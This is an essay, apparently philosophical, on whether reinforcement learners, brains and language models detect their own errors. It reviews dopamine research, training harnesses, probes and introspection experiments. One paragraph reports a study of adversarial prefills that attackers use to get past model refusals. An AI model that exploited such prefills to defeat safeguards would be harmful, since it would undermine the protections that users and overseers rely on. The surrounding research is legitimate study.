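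In *Reinforcement learning* (2022), a guide for philosophers of mind, the philosopher Julia Haas argues that the principles of reinforcement learning can help with philosophical debates about perception and desire. She describes the reinforcement learning problem as how an agent can improve its behaviour by learning from its interactions with its environment, as when a newcomer to London finds her way around with a map and some trial and error. In *The Evaluative Mind* (2023), Haas argues more broadly that the success of these methods should change how we understand the mind, which she takes to be fundamentally evaluative.

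If Haas is right, value estimates are more than an engineering convenience, and getting them wrong is one of the basic ways a mind can go wrong. This makes temporal-difference errors more interesting to philosophers, but it doesn't show that a learner detects falsehoods by computing them. When the newcomer takes an unfamiliar turning and finds herself on a busy road, she may realise that the walk will be worse than she predicted, and also that she was wrong about where the turning led. A temporal-difference error measures the change in how good her prospects are, but not what she learned about the turning.

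### Dopamine neurons

The strongest evidence that animals compute something like a temporal-difference error comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from individual dopamine neurons in monkeys with the predictions of temporal-difference learning.

In one task, a small light came on, and the monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its usual rate when the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, and nothing else happened then to prompt the change.

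The chain from A to B shows the same pattern. As the agent learns, the error at the reward shrinks toward 0. If episodes begin without warning, entering A starts to produce a positive error, because the agent's prediction jumps from 0 to nearly 1. A corresponds to the light that the monkey couldn't predict.

Schultz and colleagues listed what a brain would need in order to compute and use the error:

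- a measure of reward
- a signal for how the prediction of reward is changing
- a place where the two can be added together
- a way of sending the result to the areas that make the predictions

They proposed that dopamine neurons receive the first two, combine them, and send the result through their widespread connections to the areas that need it. If so, the whole comparison takes place inside the animal.

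They also suggested that the signal could both change the strength of connections, as in an artificial agent, and directly affect what the animal does next. In one strategy, an animal continues with an action while the error is positive and otherwise picks a new action at random. According to Schultz and colleagues, a model with this rule accounted for how bees forage on flowers whose yield varies. Such an animal would be like the cyclist who corrects a wobble, because the error would affect its current behaviour as well as its future tendencies.

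Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a causal test that used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then always accompanies the light, the rat learns little or nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and there is no prediction error to learn from. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) found that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons was enough to remove this effect, so the rats learned about the added cue. Other researchers inhibited dopamine neurons and produced the effects of a negative prediction error.

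#### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Dudhabhate and Costa say that the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) still treats the temporal-difference error as the standard interpretation of dopamine neurons' brief changes in activity.

But the interpretation doesn't explain everything dopamine does. The pattern is clearest in neurons that connect the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain, to the nucleus accumbens, and many other dopamine neurons don't show it. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the classical theory predicts no error in that case. A different assumption about how value grows near a goal can explain the rise.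 Dudhabhate and Costa consider other results impossible to reconcile with the theory, especially evidence that dopamine contributes to learning when there is no reward. Some researchers now propose that dopamine signals prediction errors about many features of the world besides value.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that how much mice learned from each pairing of a cue and a reward was proportional to the time between rewards. Mice rewarded every ten minutes would therefore learn ten times as much from each pairing as mice rewarded every minute, so both groups would learn about the same amount in an hour. This challenges another assumption, that animals learn more in a fixed period if they experience more pairings. Temporal-difference learning with a fixed step size doesn't predict the result. The study explains it with a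 model of retrospective learning, in which the animal works back from a reward to what came before it.

These disagreements affect the comparison between animals and artificial agents. If dopamine carries errors about many features, animals may register that they are in C when they expected B, which a value estimate can't represent. If the retrospective model is right, dopamine is a worse example of a later prediction correcting an earlier one. Neither result would change what artificial agents do, because their code computes δ either way.

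### Errors without mistakes, and mistakes without errors

In the recordings of omitted rewards that Schultz and colleagues published, firing dropped after the monkey made a mistake in the task and therefore got no juice. But their theory predicts the same drop if the monkey does everything right and the juice valve jams, because the prediction error depends only on rewards and predictions.

Suppose that B, in the chain from A to B, now gives a reward of either 0 or 1, with equal odds. Its true value is 0.5, and the agent's estimate is also 0.5. The error is then either 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 or 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it is never 0, even though the estimate is correct. With a step size of 0.5, the agent changes its correct estimate to 0.75 or 0.25. A step size of 0.01 changes it only to 0.505 or 0.495, but the error is just as large.

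An incorrect estimate shows up only in the average error. If V(B) is 0.6, the errors are +0.4 and −0.6, with an average of −0.1. A single error of −0.6 is hardly evidence of a mistake, because a correct estimate of 0.5 could have produced an error of −0.5. Over 100 visits, chance typically shifts the average by about 0.05, so an average of −0.1 would be fairly good evidence. This is why Schultz and colleagues treat predictions as correct once the average error is 0. The usual algorithm doesn't calculate this average, but with a small step size its estimate drifts down toward 0.5 because the negative errors outweigh the positive ones.

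The error is also the same whether the agent is unlucky or confused. Suppose B is really two rooms that look identical to the agent, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and the agent enters each half the time. The rewards and errors are the same as before, but each outcome now depends on a fact that the agent failed to register, as the classifier failed to register that the wrinkles were paint.

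An incorrect estimate for a later state can even make the agent change a correct estimate for an earlier one. In the original chain, where B always gives a reward of 1, suppose that V(A) has reached its true value of 1 but an engineer has accidentally reset V(B) to 0. When the agent moves from A to B, it computes an error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and lowers V(A) to 0.5. Further episodes will repair both estimates, because the reward at the end keeps moving V(B) back toward 1.

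In other cases, nothing corrects a false estimate. Suppose an agent moves between states C and D forever, with no reward and no discounting. The true value of each state is 0. If the agent estimates both values at 7, its predictions agree with each other, so the error at every step is 0 + 7 − 7 = 0 and the estimates never change.

| Situation | Estimate | True value | Temporal-difference error | Is the estimate wrong? |
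|---|---|---|---|---|
| B in the first episode | 0 | 1 | +1 | Yes |
| B pays 0 or 1 at even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 | No |
| A after someone resets V(B) | 1 | 1 | −1 | No |
| C or D in the endless loop | 7 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The loop is an unusual case because it has no discount and no end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first error would be 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 7 = −0.7, and the estimates would gradually fall to 0. An ending would also produce an error, because no reward can follow the end and its value is fixed at 0. Mathematicians have proved that, in tasks with an end or a discount, the estimates approach the true values if the agent keeps to one way of acting, stores a separate estimate for each state, keeps visiting every state and reduces its step size at a suitable rate.

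The examples suggest that a temporal-difference error is evidence of a mistake, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the task. Detection doesn't have to be perfect, since a smoke alarm that sometimes responds to burnt toast still detects fires. But when the reward at B is random, every visit produces an error, whether or not the estimate is right. At a single step, the agent detects only that its latest information disagrees with its previous prediction. If it detects that the prediction was false, it does so through the combined effect of many steps.

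### Where the subtraction happens

Reinforcement learning researchers often say that the agent computes its temporal-difference error. The field's usual diagram, which Butlin reproduces, has only two boxes, an agent and an environment. The environment sends states and rewards to the agent, and the agent sends back actions. Everything outside the environment therefore belongs to the agent, including the code that updates its estimates.

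In systems built from neural networks, the parts are more separate. An actor network takes in a state and outputs probabilities for actions, while a critic network takes in a state and outputs a value estimate. The training harness runs the critic on two successive states, adds the reward to the difference between the two estimates to get δ, and uses δ to change the weights of both networks. Neither network normally receives δ as an input. When training ends, engineers can keep the actor and delete the critic and the harness.

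"The agent computes it" is therefore true if the agent is the whole training system, and false if the agent is the network that chooses the actions. The critic is an intermediate case, because it produces both predictions but doesn't compare them. The problem is less serious for a program that stores V(A) and V(B) in a table and updates them as it acts, because there is no separate network that could be the real agent.

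Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue from the viewpoint of reinforcement learning, in *Agency is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference. Someone who accepts this might say the same about error detection, so that the training system detects errors in one frame and the actor fails to do so in another. But in every frame, the subtraction affects the actor only through changes to its weights, and the subtraction stops when the harness is gone.

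In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, on whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, Butlin notes that the harness normally changes the weights only after the network has processed an input. He considers this a reason to deny that the network has an experience that evaluates the input, assuming that any such experience would have to occur during the processing. The timing also counts against saying that the actor detects its error.

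His talk also includes systems that don't fit this pattern. During play, the Go program AlphaGo uses its value network to evaluate positions that might arise, and these evaluations affect which move it chooses. This requires no reward or further learning. If early evaluations favour a move but later positions are rated lower, the search reduces its estimate for that move. One prediction thus corrects another in time to affect the current decision, although the search code combines them, not the value network. But the program is comparing simulated positions, so it could still be wrong about how its opponent will reply.

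Many reinforcement learners have no value estimates to compare. Some methods for training language models leave out the critic and compare each response's score with the average score for a group of responses to the same prompt. The harness still uses an error-like quantity, but neither number in the comparison is the network's prediction of its own reward. Training by reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee even the limited self-correction in the A and B example.

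### Three questions about the two kinds of training

If the critic is a neural network, the harness can train it with the same procedure as the one-weight network. Suppose the critic has a separate weight for each state and outputs that weight as its estimate. In the second episode, the harness uses 0 + 0.5 as the target for A, treating the 0.5 as a fixed number although it came from the critic. The critic's output for A is 0, so half the squared difference is 0.125 and the gradient is −0.5. With a step size of 0.5, the weight for A rises to 0.25, as in the table of episodes.

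| Question | Supervised classifier | Actor-critic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the comparison? | In the harness, between the output and a supplied target | Usually in the harness, between the critic's estimate and a target that includes its next estimate |
| Does the system that acts use the result? | The harness changes the classifier's weights | The harness changes the weights of the critic and the actor |
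| Who or what set the standard? | Whoever or whatever supplied the target | The reward, the environment and the agent's own way of acting |

The comparison therefore happens in much the same place in both kinds of training, but the compared quantities come from different sources. When the agent moved from A to B in the second episode, the reward was 0 and both predictions came from the critic. A supervised harness without a target would have nothing to compare with the output. The critic's prediction of 0.5 for B still came from a reward in the first episode, though, and without any rewards its estimates would stop reflecting the task, as they did in the endless loop.

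Reinforcement learners and classifiers also use the error in similar ways, but correcting a reinforcement learner's actor changes which states it meets and which rewards it collects, and so affects the evidence for later corrections. A classifier's next photograph doesn't depend on its last answer. If Schultz and colleagues are right that dopamine also directly affects an animal's next action, animals use the error in a way that neither of these artificial systems does.

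The classifier and the reinforcement learner differ most in the standard used to measure their errors. The correct label for a photograph of a panda doesn't change when the classifier improves. A reinforcement learner's designers usually choose the reward, but nobody writes down the correct value of A, which depends partly on what the agent will do. If going left from A earns 1 and going right earns nothing, A is worth 0.5 to an agent that goes left half the time. Once the agent has learned to go left nine times in ten, A is worth 0.9, and an estimate of 0.5 is now too low.

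## Whether trained networks compute error signals while they run

In actor-critic training, the harness usually does the subtraction that produces the error, so removing the harness stops that subtraction. But gradient descent can train a network to do many calculations of its own, including subtraction, and a language model's next input often shows whether its last prediction was correct. A frozen network's activations, the values its units take while they process an input, could therefore register a mistake.

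### Three tests for an internal error signal

Researchers usually look for error signals with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe can separate the network's wrong answers from its right ones, the activations carry information about error and pass the readout test.

Probing a network for signs of wrong answers is too weak a test to settle the dispute. A probe can find information that the network itself doesn't use, just as a forester can read past droughts from the widths of a tree's rings, which the tree makes no use of. The probe also learns from examples that somebody has already marked right or wrong. Its success shows that an observer can detect the network's errors, which people who call those errors observer-relative already accept.

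To pass the comparison test, the signal must depend on the difference between an outcome and the network's own earlier prediction. Networks get more hard questions wrong, so a unit that activates on hard questions would help a probe find wrong answers without comparing any outcome with a prediction.

The intervention test requires that changing the signal changes what the network does next in a way that fits the signal's supposed meaning. A general drop in performance isn't enough, because damage to almost any part of a network can cause one.

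### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Some networks keep learning after training ends, which is a good reason to look for error signals in their activity. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Jane Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which activity from one step feeds into the next, on families of related tasks. In one family, the network chose between two slot machines whose odds changed from game to game. As in the earlier *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), the network received its last choice and the resulting reward as inputs. After its weights were fixed, it could try two new machines and come to favour the one that paid more often. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains that slow changes to the weights had produced a network that ran a second, faster learning procedure in its activity.

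The same review describes evidence that brains do something similar. Hattori and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which the better choice kept switching. Learning across sessions relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on that area's ongoing activity.

Improvement of this kind doesn't show that a network computes errors. Suppose a machine pays 1, 0, 1 and 1. A learner that corrects its estimate after each play has an estimate of 2/3 after the third. The fourth payment exceeds that estimate by 1/3, and with a step size of 1/4 the learner raises its estimate to 3/4. A learner that only counts wins and plays also gets 3/4. The two would make the same choices, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart.

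#### Gradient descent in attention layers

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers let the computation at one position in a text use information from earlier positions. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) how such layers could carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt gives two examples of a rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the output for 3. The layers in effect fit a one-weight model, y = Wx, with W starting at 0, so the errors on the two examples are initially 2 and 4. The first layer multiplies each error by its input and adds a tenth of the sum to W, which becomes 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The errors are now 1 and 2, and the second layer raises W to 1.5. The answer for 3 has gone from 0 to 3 to 4.5, approaching the correct value of 6. The remaining errors exist only as activity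 at the positions of the two examples, and W isn't one of the network's own weights.

Von Oswald and colleagues also found strong evidence that transformers made only of attention layers learn this solution when trained on simple regression tasks. Such a network passes the comparison test in a limited way. Its later layers use the difference between a prediction and a correct output, but the correct outputs were in the prompt before the network made any prediction.

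*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers instead use a second-order method, which also accounts for how sharply the loss curves. This matters here because some second-order methods work without computing misses. The best W for the two examples is 10, the sum of each input times its output, divided by 5, the sum of the squared inputs. One of these methods finds W by approximating 1/5 more and more closely and multiplying the result by 10.

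| Step | W by gradient descent | W by the second-order method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

The second-order method reaches the answer faster without comparing a predicted output with the output in an example. A network can therefore learn from examples in its prompt without an error signal for them.

The evidence is weaker for language models trained on ordinary text. Earlier studies had found that putting examples in a prompt and training on the same examples had similar effects. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) showed that even untrained networks, which can't learn from a prompt, got comparable similarity scores. It also pointed out that in gradient descent, the change to an early layer depends on error signals from later layers, whereas in a forward pass the early layer finishes before the later ones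 begin.

### Temporal-difference errors inside a language model

In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work from regression to reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B, a model originally trained to predict text.

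Llama 3 70B played a game described in its prompt. In each round it chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, chose again and received points. Each of 100 runs lasted 30 rounds, and a program made random choices in the first seven rounds so that the model would see a range of outcomes. The model scored better than chance and often found the best strategy, while a version with 8 billion parameters didn't improve. A learner that uses temporal-difference errors and looks ahead to later rewards fitted the larger model's choices better than a learner that considers only the next reward.

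The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that redescribe the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned list. In block 34 of the model's 80, they found a feature whose activity correlated at 0.58 with the fitted learner's temporal-difference errors, which account for about a third of the variation in that activity. When the researchers changed the rules or the rewards partway through a run, the feature's activity jumped much as the errors did.

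Setting the error feature to zero before each choice made the model earn significantly fewer points and made its choices less like those of the fitted learner. Removing a different feature from the same block, the one least related to the errors, didn't make the choices less like the learner's. Multiplying the error feature by −10 also weakened the traces of values and errors in later blocks.

In another task, the model read the moves of separate agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Removing four features that tracked the agents' errors made the predictions much worse, while removing unrelated features barely affected them. But the model was tracking the agents' errors, not its own, much as a sports commentator can follow how far a team has fallen short of its own expectations without having shared them.

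In a third task, Demircan and colleagues had the model itself predict the next point in a random walk through 15 named points in three clusters, with no rewards. Each point led to about four others, so even a perfect predictor would have been right only about a quarter of the time. One feature correlated at 0.60 with the errors of a learner that predicts which points will come up over a longer stretch of the walk. Setting that feature to zero lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent.

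These features pass the readout and intervention tests. They only partly pass the comparison test, because they match the errors of learners the researchers built, and nobody has traced how Llama subtracts its own predictions from outcomes. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain the circuits involved.

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) address part of this gap in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*. They had models continue their solutions to maths problems several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often the models reached the right answer. If a paragraph raised the success rate from 0.3 to 0.8, that paragraph's error was +0.5. A small set of units, which they called dopamine neurons, tracked these changes. Another small set, the value neurons, tracked the chance of success.

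In a model with 7 billion parameters, setting 1 per cent of the units in one layer to zero lowered accuracy from 75.2 per cent to an average of 20.3 per cent when the units were value neurons, and to 74.6 per cent when they were chosen at random. Removing value neurons from early layers also stopped the dopamine neurons in later layers from tracking the changes, as one would expect if the model computed the change from its own estimates of value. But these interventions removed the estimates, not the error signal. Xu and colleagues also call their causal evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with units with unusually large activations.

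### Probes for wrong answers

Researchers were probing language models for truth before reasoning models existed. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), for example, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. Reasoning models are a better test of self-correction because they write out long solutions and often reach several answers before choosing a final one.

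Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to judge these intermediate answers. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, a probe scored 0.84 on competition mathematics. Another experiment with the same model showed that some information about whether an answer would be right was present before the answer was. A tenth of the way through the passage leading to an answer, a probe's judgements were already correct about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent at best.

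Zhang and colleagues then used a program to stop the model once the probe gave an answer a high probability of being correct. This cut token use by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy, so the model had been generating tokens after its activations already indicated that it was right. They conclude that the models fail to use this information efficiently. The result does not show whether the models use it at all, since the program decided when to stop.

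#### Whether the model uses the information

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared what a probe could detect in models with the confidence the models stated. On maths problems, a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.95, yet the model's average confidence rating for its wrong solutions was 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 for its right ones. A probe on a reasoning model scored 0.85. In several ordinary models, the probe also separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem, so it wasn't only detecting hard problems. This check found no such effect in the reasoning model, but only 14 problems were available for it.

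Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to fix mistakes, with little success. Subtracting it from the activations changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Having the models retry their solutions lowered accuracy by 3 points. In the smaller model, blending in activations from a correct solution reduced accuracy from 65 per cent to zero. They concluded that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal".

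That conclusion goes beyond the experiments. Yuan and colleagues measured whether their edits made the answers correct, but a model may use an error signal even if changing the signal doesn't correct its answer. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the model rechecks its work or reports less confidence. The blending experiment is especially hard to interpret because it made the model's output incoherent.

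Probes may also owe less of their accuracy to the network's internal state than they appear to. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested a probe on reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and it scored 0.81 on both. But a classifier given only 11 features of the written solution, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, a text-only classifier scored 0.59, but it was given only the words of the first step.

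Subhnil and colleagues also restarted the models at many points in their failed solutions to find out when, if ever, each solution became unrecoverable. Some were recoverable until a single step ruined them. The probe for the larger model rated 81 per cent of these as more likely right than wrong, and did the same for 47 per cent of the failed solutions that stayed recoverable throughout. None of the individual probes located the ruinous step better than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. A probe trained differently on the same activations rated the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

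#### Whether a probe works on new tasks

If a network had a general error signal, a probe that detected it in one subject should also work in others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Probe trained on | School maths | Competition maths | Harder competition maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Competition maths | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
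| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The probes transferred well between the two easier kinds of maths, but a probe trained on school maths did little better than guessing on logic puzzles. Transfer from the puzzles to school maths worked better, perhaps because the puzzles were hard to judge even for a probe trained on them.

Other studies found larger failures. According to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), probes for different tasks mostly rely on unrelated patterns of activity. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on three others. Results also vary between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how far probes beat a baseline that always gives the more common label. On new datasets, a Llama model's probes kept 81 per cent of their advantage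 on average, while a Gemma model's and a Qwen model's did worse than the baseline.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that a general signal is missing, because a probe can rely on any clue that works in its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* also reports that training on several datasets together raised performance on an unseen one, by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the instruction-tuned models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reached a similar result with Llama 3.3 70B. Some of its single-subject probes failed on other subjects, but a probe trained on every subject did well on all of them. That is weaker evidence of a general signal than a probe succeeding on a subject left out of its training. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (November 2026) still described transfer across datasets as challenging.

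#### Signals that come after an answer

A model that always gives its most probable answer can't use the same probabilities to conclude that another answer is better. If it assigns 0.4 to one answer and 0.35 to the next most probable, it is unsure, but the answer it gives is still the more probable one. To detect a mistake, it needs a second evaluation that can produce a different result from the first.

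*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports a signal of this kind. Models store an evaluation of their answer that drives the confidence they express and can differ from the answer's probability. The evaluation also predicts which errors a model can correct when it tries again, but no signal in the model's outward behaviour did. The paper hypothesises that reasoning models have learned to use this evaluation to decide when to backtrack.

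Some models backtrack without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that carry out their intermediate steps in activations. In 32 per cent of cases, a model favoured one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it. Accuracy was 34 per cent higher in these cases. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

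These reversals correct the current answer, whereas gradient descent changes only later answers. But a reversal could happen without any error signal marking the first answer as wrong. A slower process that weighs more of the evidence might overtake a faster one that responds to resemblance.

### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, which tests more directly whether a model checks its output against an earlier internal state. The experimenter showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

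The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To test whether the model used its earlier activity, Lindsey injected a pattern representing bread into that activity as the model processed the sentence, before it reached the filled-in word. The model then tended to accept the word as intentional, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

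Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching word significantly reduced how often the model called its reply an accident, within a range of layers centred slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting the pattern after the filled-in word didn't have a similar effect. Lindsey also injected unrelated words as a control, and checked that the model could still copy out the sentence. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but many of the other models tested also showed it.

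In this experiment, the outcome is the word in the reply, and changing the model's earlier state changes its verdict on that word. This is good evidence that the model passes the comparison and intervention tests. But the injection altered how the model represented the sentence, so the model could have judged that "bread" suited the altered sentence without using any record of what it had intended to say. Lindsey notes that there is a range of possibilities between rereading the input and using a stored intention.

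#### Follow-ups

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied Llama 3.1 70B with a related method. They gave it open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food, and sometimes started its reply with a topic it probably wouldn't have chosen, such as haggis. The model then had to judge whether the beginning of its answer was prefilled, meaning that someone else had written it. In five subject areas, the probability that it answered "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

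A transformer stores keys and values for each token and uses them when processing later tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey replaced the stored entries for the open question with entries from a request to describe haggis. The probability of the verdict fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. In all eight areas tested, the reverse change made the model disown answers it had written. The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when about to give its verdict.

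They interpret the stored entries as a record of what the model intended to write. The model usually settles on a topic before its first word, which supports this reading. But replacing the entries also changed the question available to the model, and an answer about haggis fits a request to describe haggis. As with the injected word, the result is clearer evidence of a comparison with an earlier internal state than of a comparison with an intention.

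Many models lack this ability. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested ten openly available models on replies that an attacker had begun for them to get past their refusals. None of the models reliably recognised that the replies weren't its own, and on average they claimed to have intended them 25.3 per cent of the time.

In a separate test, Lindsey injected concepts and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best setting, and it never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) broadly replicated the effect in a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts, but found that the models often noticed an injection and then named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of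 Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced part of the mechanism. The injected pattern activates features in early layers, and these suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". These results concern a model's ability to notice interference with its activity, which is different from noticing its own mistakes.

### A model's surprise at the last token

A language model receives each token of a text one position after predicting it, so it could in principle compute its own loss on that token. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that Llama 3.1 70B represents something close to this loss, which they call surprise. Its activations track how unlikely the latest token was under the model's previous prediction.

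The signal affects how confident the model is about what comes next. The researchers measured this confidence with entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is about 0.33, which is also the average surprise to expect. The surprise is 0.11 if the likely token comes next and 2.30 if the unlikely one does. The experiments kept the preceding text fixed and varied only the next token. The further that token's surprise exceeded the expected level, the more the model's entropy tended to rise at the following position.

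To test whether the internal signal caused this, they shifted the activations toward the average pattern for high or low surprise. Shifting toward high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and toward low surprise lowered it. The model also carried a readable signal of its own entropy, but that signal failed the intervention test, because steering it across its whole range moved the output entropy by only about 0.04 to 0.06.

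The evidence that surprise passes the comparison test is good but indirect. When five models read one another's replies, each had lower entropy on its own text than on any other model's. This would be expected if each model were checking the text against its own predictions, rather than just finding unusual words harder to continue from, but a model might also recognise its own style. The difference in entropy was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. Asvin G. and Lindsey haven't identified how the surprise signal changes the model's confidence.

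The mechanism behind the "prefilled" verdicts is separate from the patterns for surprise and entropy. Transferring only the part of the replacement's effect that lay within those patterns didn't change the verdict, but transferring only the remainder changed it as much as the full replacement had.

### Surprise and falsehood

The results differ in which tests they pass.

| Signal | Readout | Comparison with an earlier prediction | Intervention |
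|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference features in Llama 3 70B | Yes | Partly, since they match a fitted learner's errors | Yes |
| Correctness signals in reasoning models | Yes, but often only within a subject | Not shown | Not shown |
| Earlier state behind verdicts on prefilled words | Yes, through the model's answers | Yes, but perhaps with the question and not an intention | Yes |
| Surprise at the last token in Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Yes, on indirect evidence | Yes |

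Llama 3.1 70B appears to compare its prediction with the outcome at each token and to use the result, with no harness running and nobody reading its activations. This surprise signal is a problem for the view that a frozen network's errors exist only for observers because nothing inside the network compares its predictions with outcomes. The model also seems to meet much of Bickhard's condition for error, since it indicates what will come next and its later processing depends on whether that happens.

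But a surprising token isn't always false, just as a large loss doesn't always mean a false prediction. If a model strongly favours "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the signal is weak when the program that samples its tokens picks "Sydney" and strong when it picks the correct answer, "Canberra".

Correctness probes come closer to detecting falsehood, since researchers train them on whether answers are right. But we lack evidence that the models use what the probes find. A direct test would be to raise the correctness signal halfway through a wrong solution, or lower it halfway through a right one, and count how often the model goes back to check its work.

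## Whether the standard of error must come from the learner

Even if a model rechecked its work whenever its internal correctness signal fell, training would have produced that signal, and people would have chosen what the training rewarded. Bickhard and Terveen would object that the standard isn't the model's own, since they treat a criterion built in by a designer as a minor variant of an external tutor. Reinforcement learning researchers, however, put the standard outside the learner on purpose.

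### Reward outside the agent but inside the skull

Sutton and Barto, by convention, place reward outside the agent. They count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of its environment, and reward must be among these things because it defines the agent's task. If an agent in the chain from A to B could set its own reward, it could give itself a reward of 1 at every step in A and would have no reason to go to B.

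The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its reward depends on its actions and still struggle to earn it, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube turns without being able to solve it.

The boundary between agent and environment also doesn't have to be the surface of a body. A robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment of the program that controls them. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, apply the same idea to animals. They distinguish the external environment, which is the world around the animal, from the internal environment, which consists of systems inside the animal that its decision-making part can't control at will, including the ones that produce reward. A hungry rat, for example, can decide whether to press a lever, but it can't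 decide to stop being hungry or to find sawdust satisfying. On this view, all reward arises inside the animal, for example in its dopamine system, but outside the agent.

Whether an animal's standard of error is internal therefore depends on what counts as the learner, because the standard is inside the whole animal but outside the part that makes decisions. A harness that calculates rewards is similarly inside the training system but outside the model, although an engineer can quickly rewrite its reward function.

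### Evolution and teachers

Animals don't choose their reward circuits. Natural selection gave them hunger and pain, and a child who snatches her hand from a stove didn't decide that burns are bad. Other people also supply standards. A child who writes "thier" learns that it is wrong because an adult corrects it.

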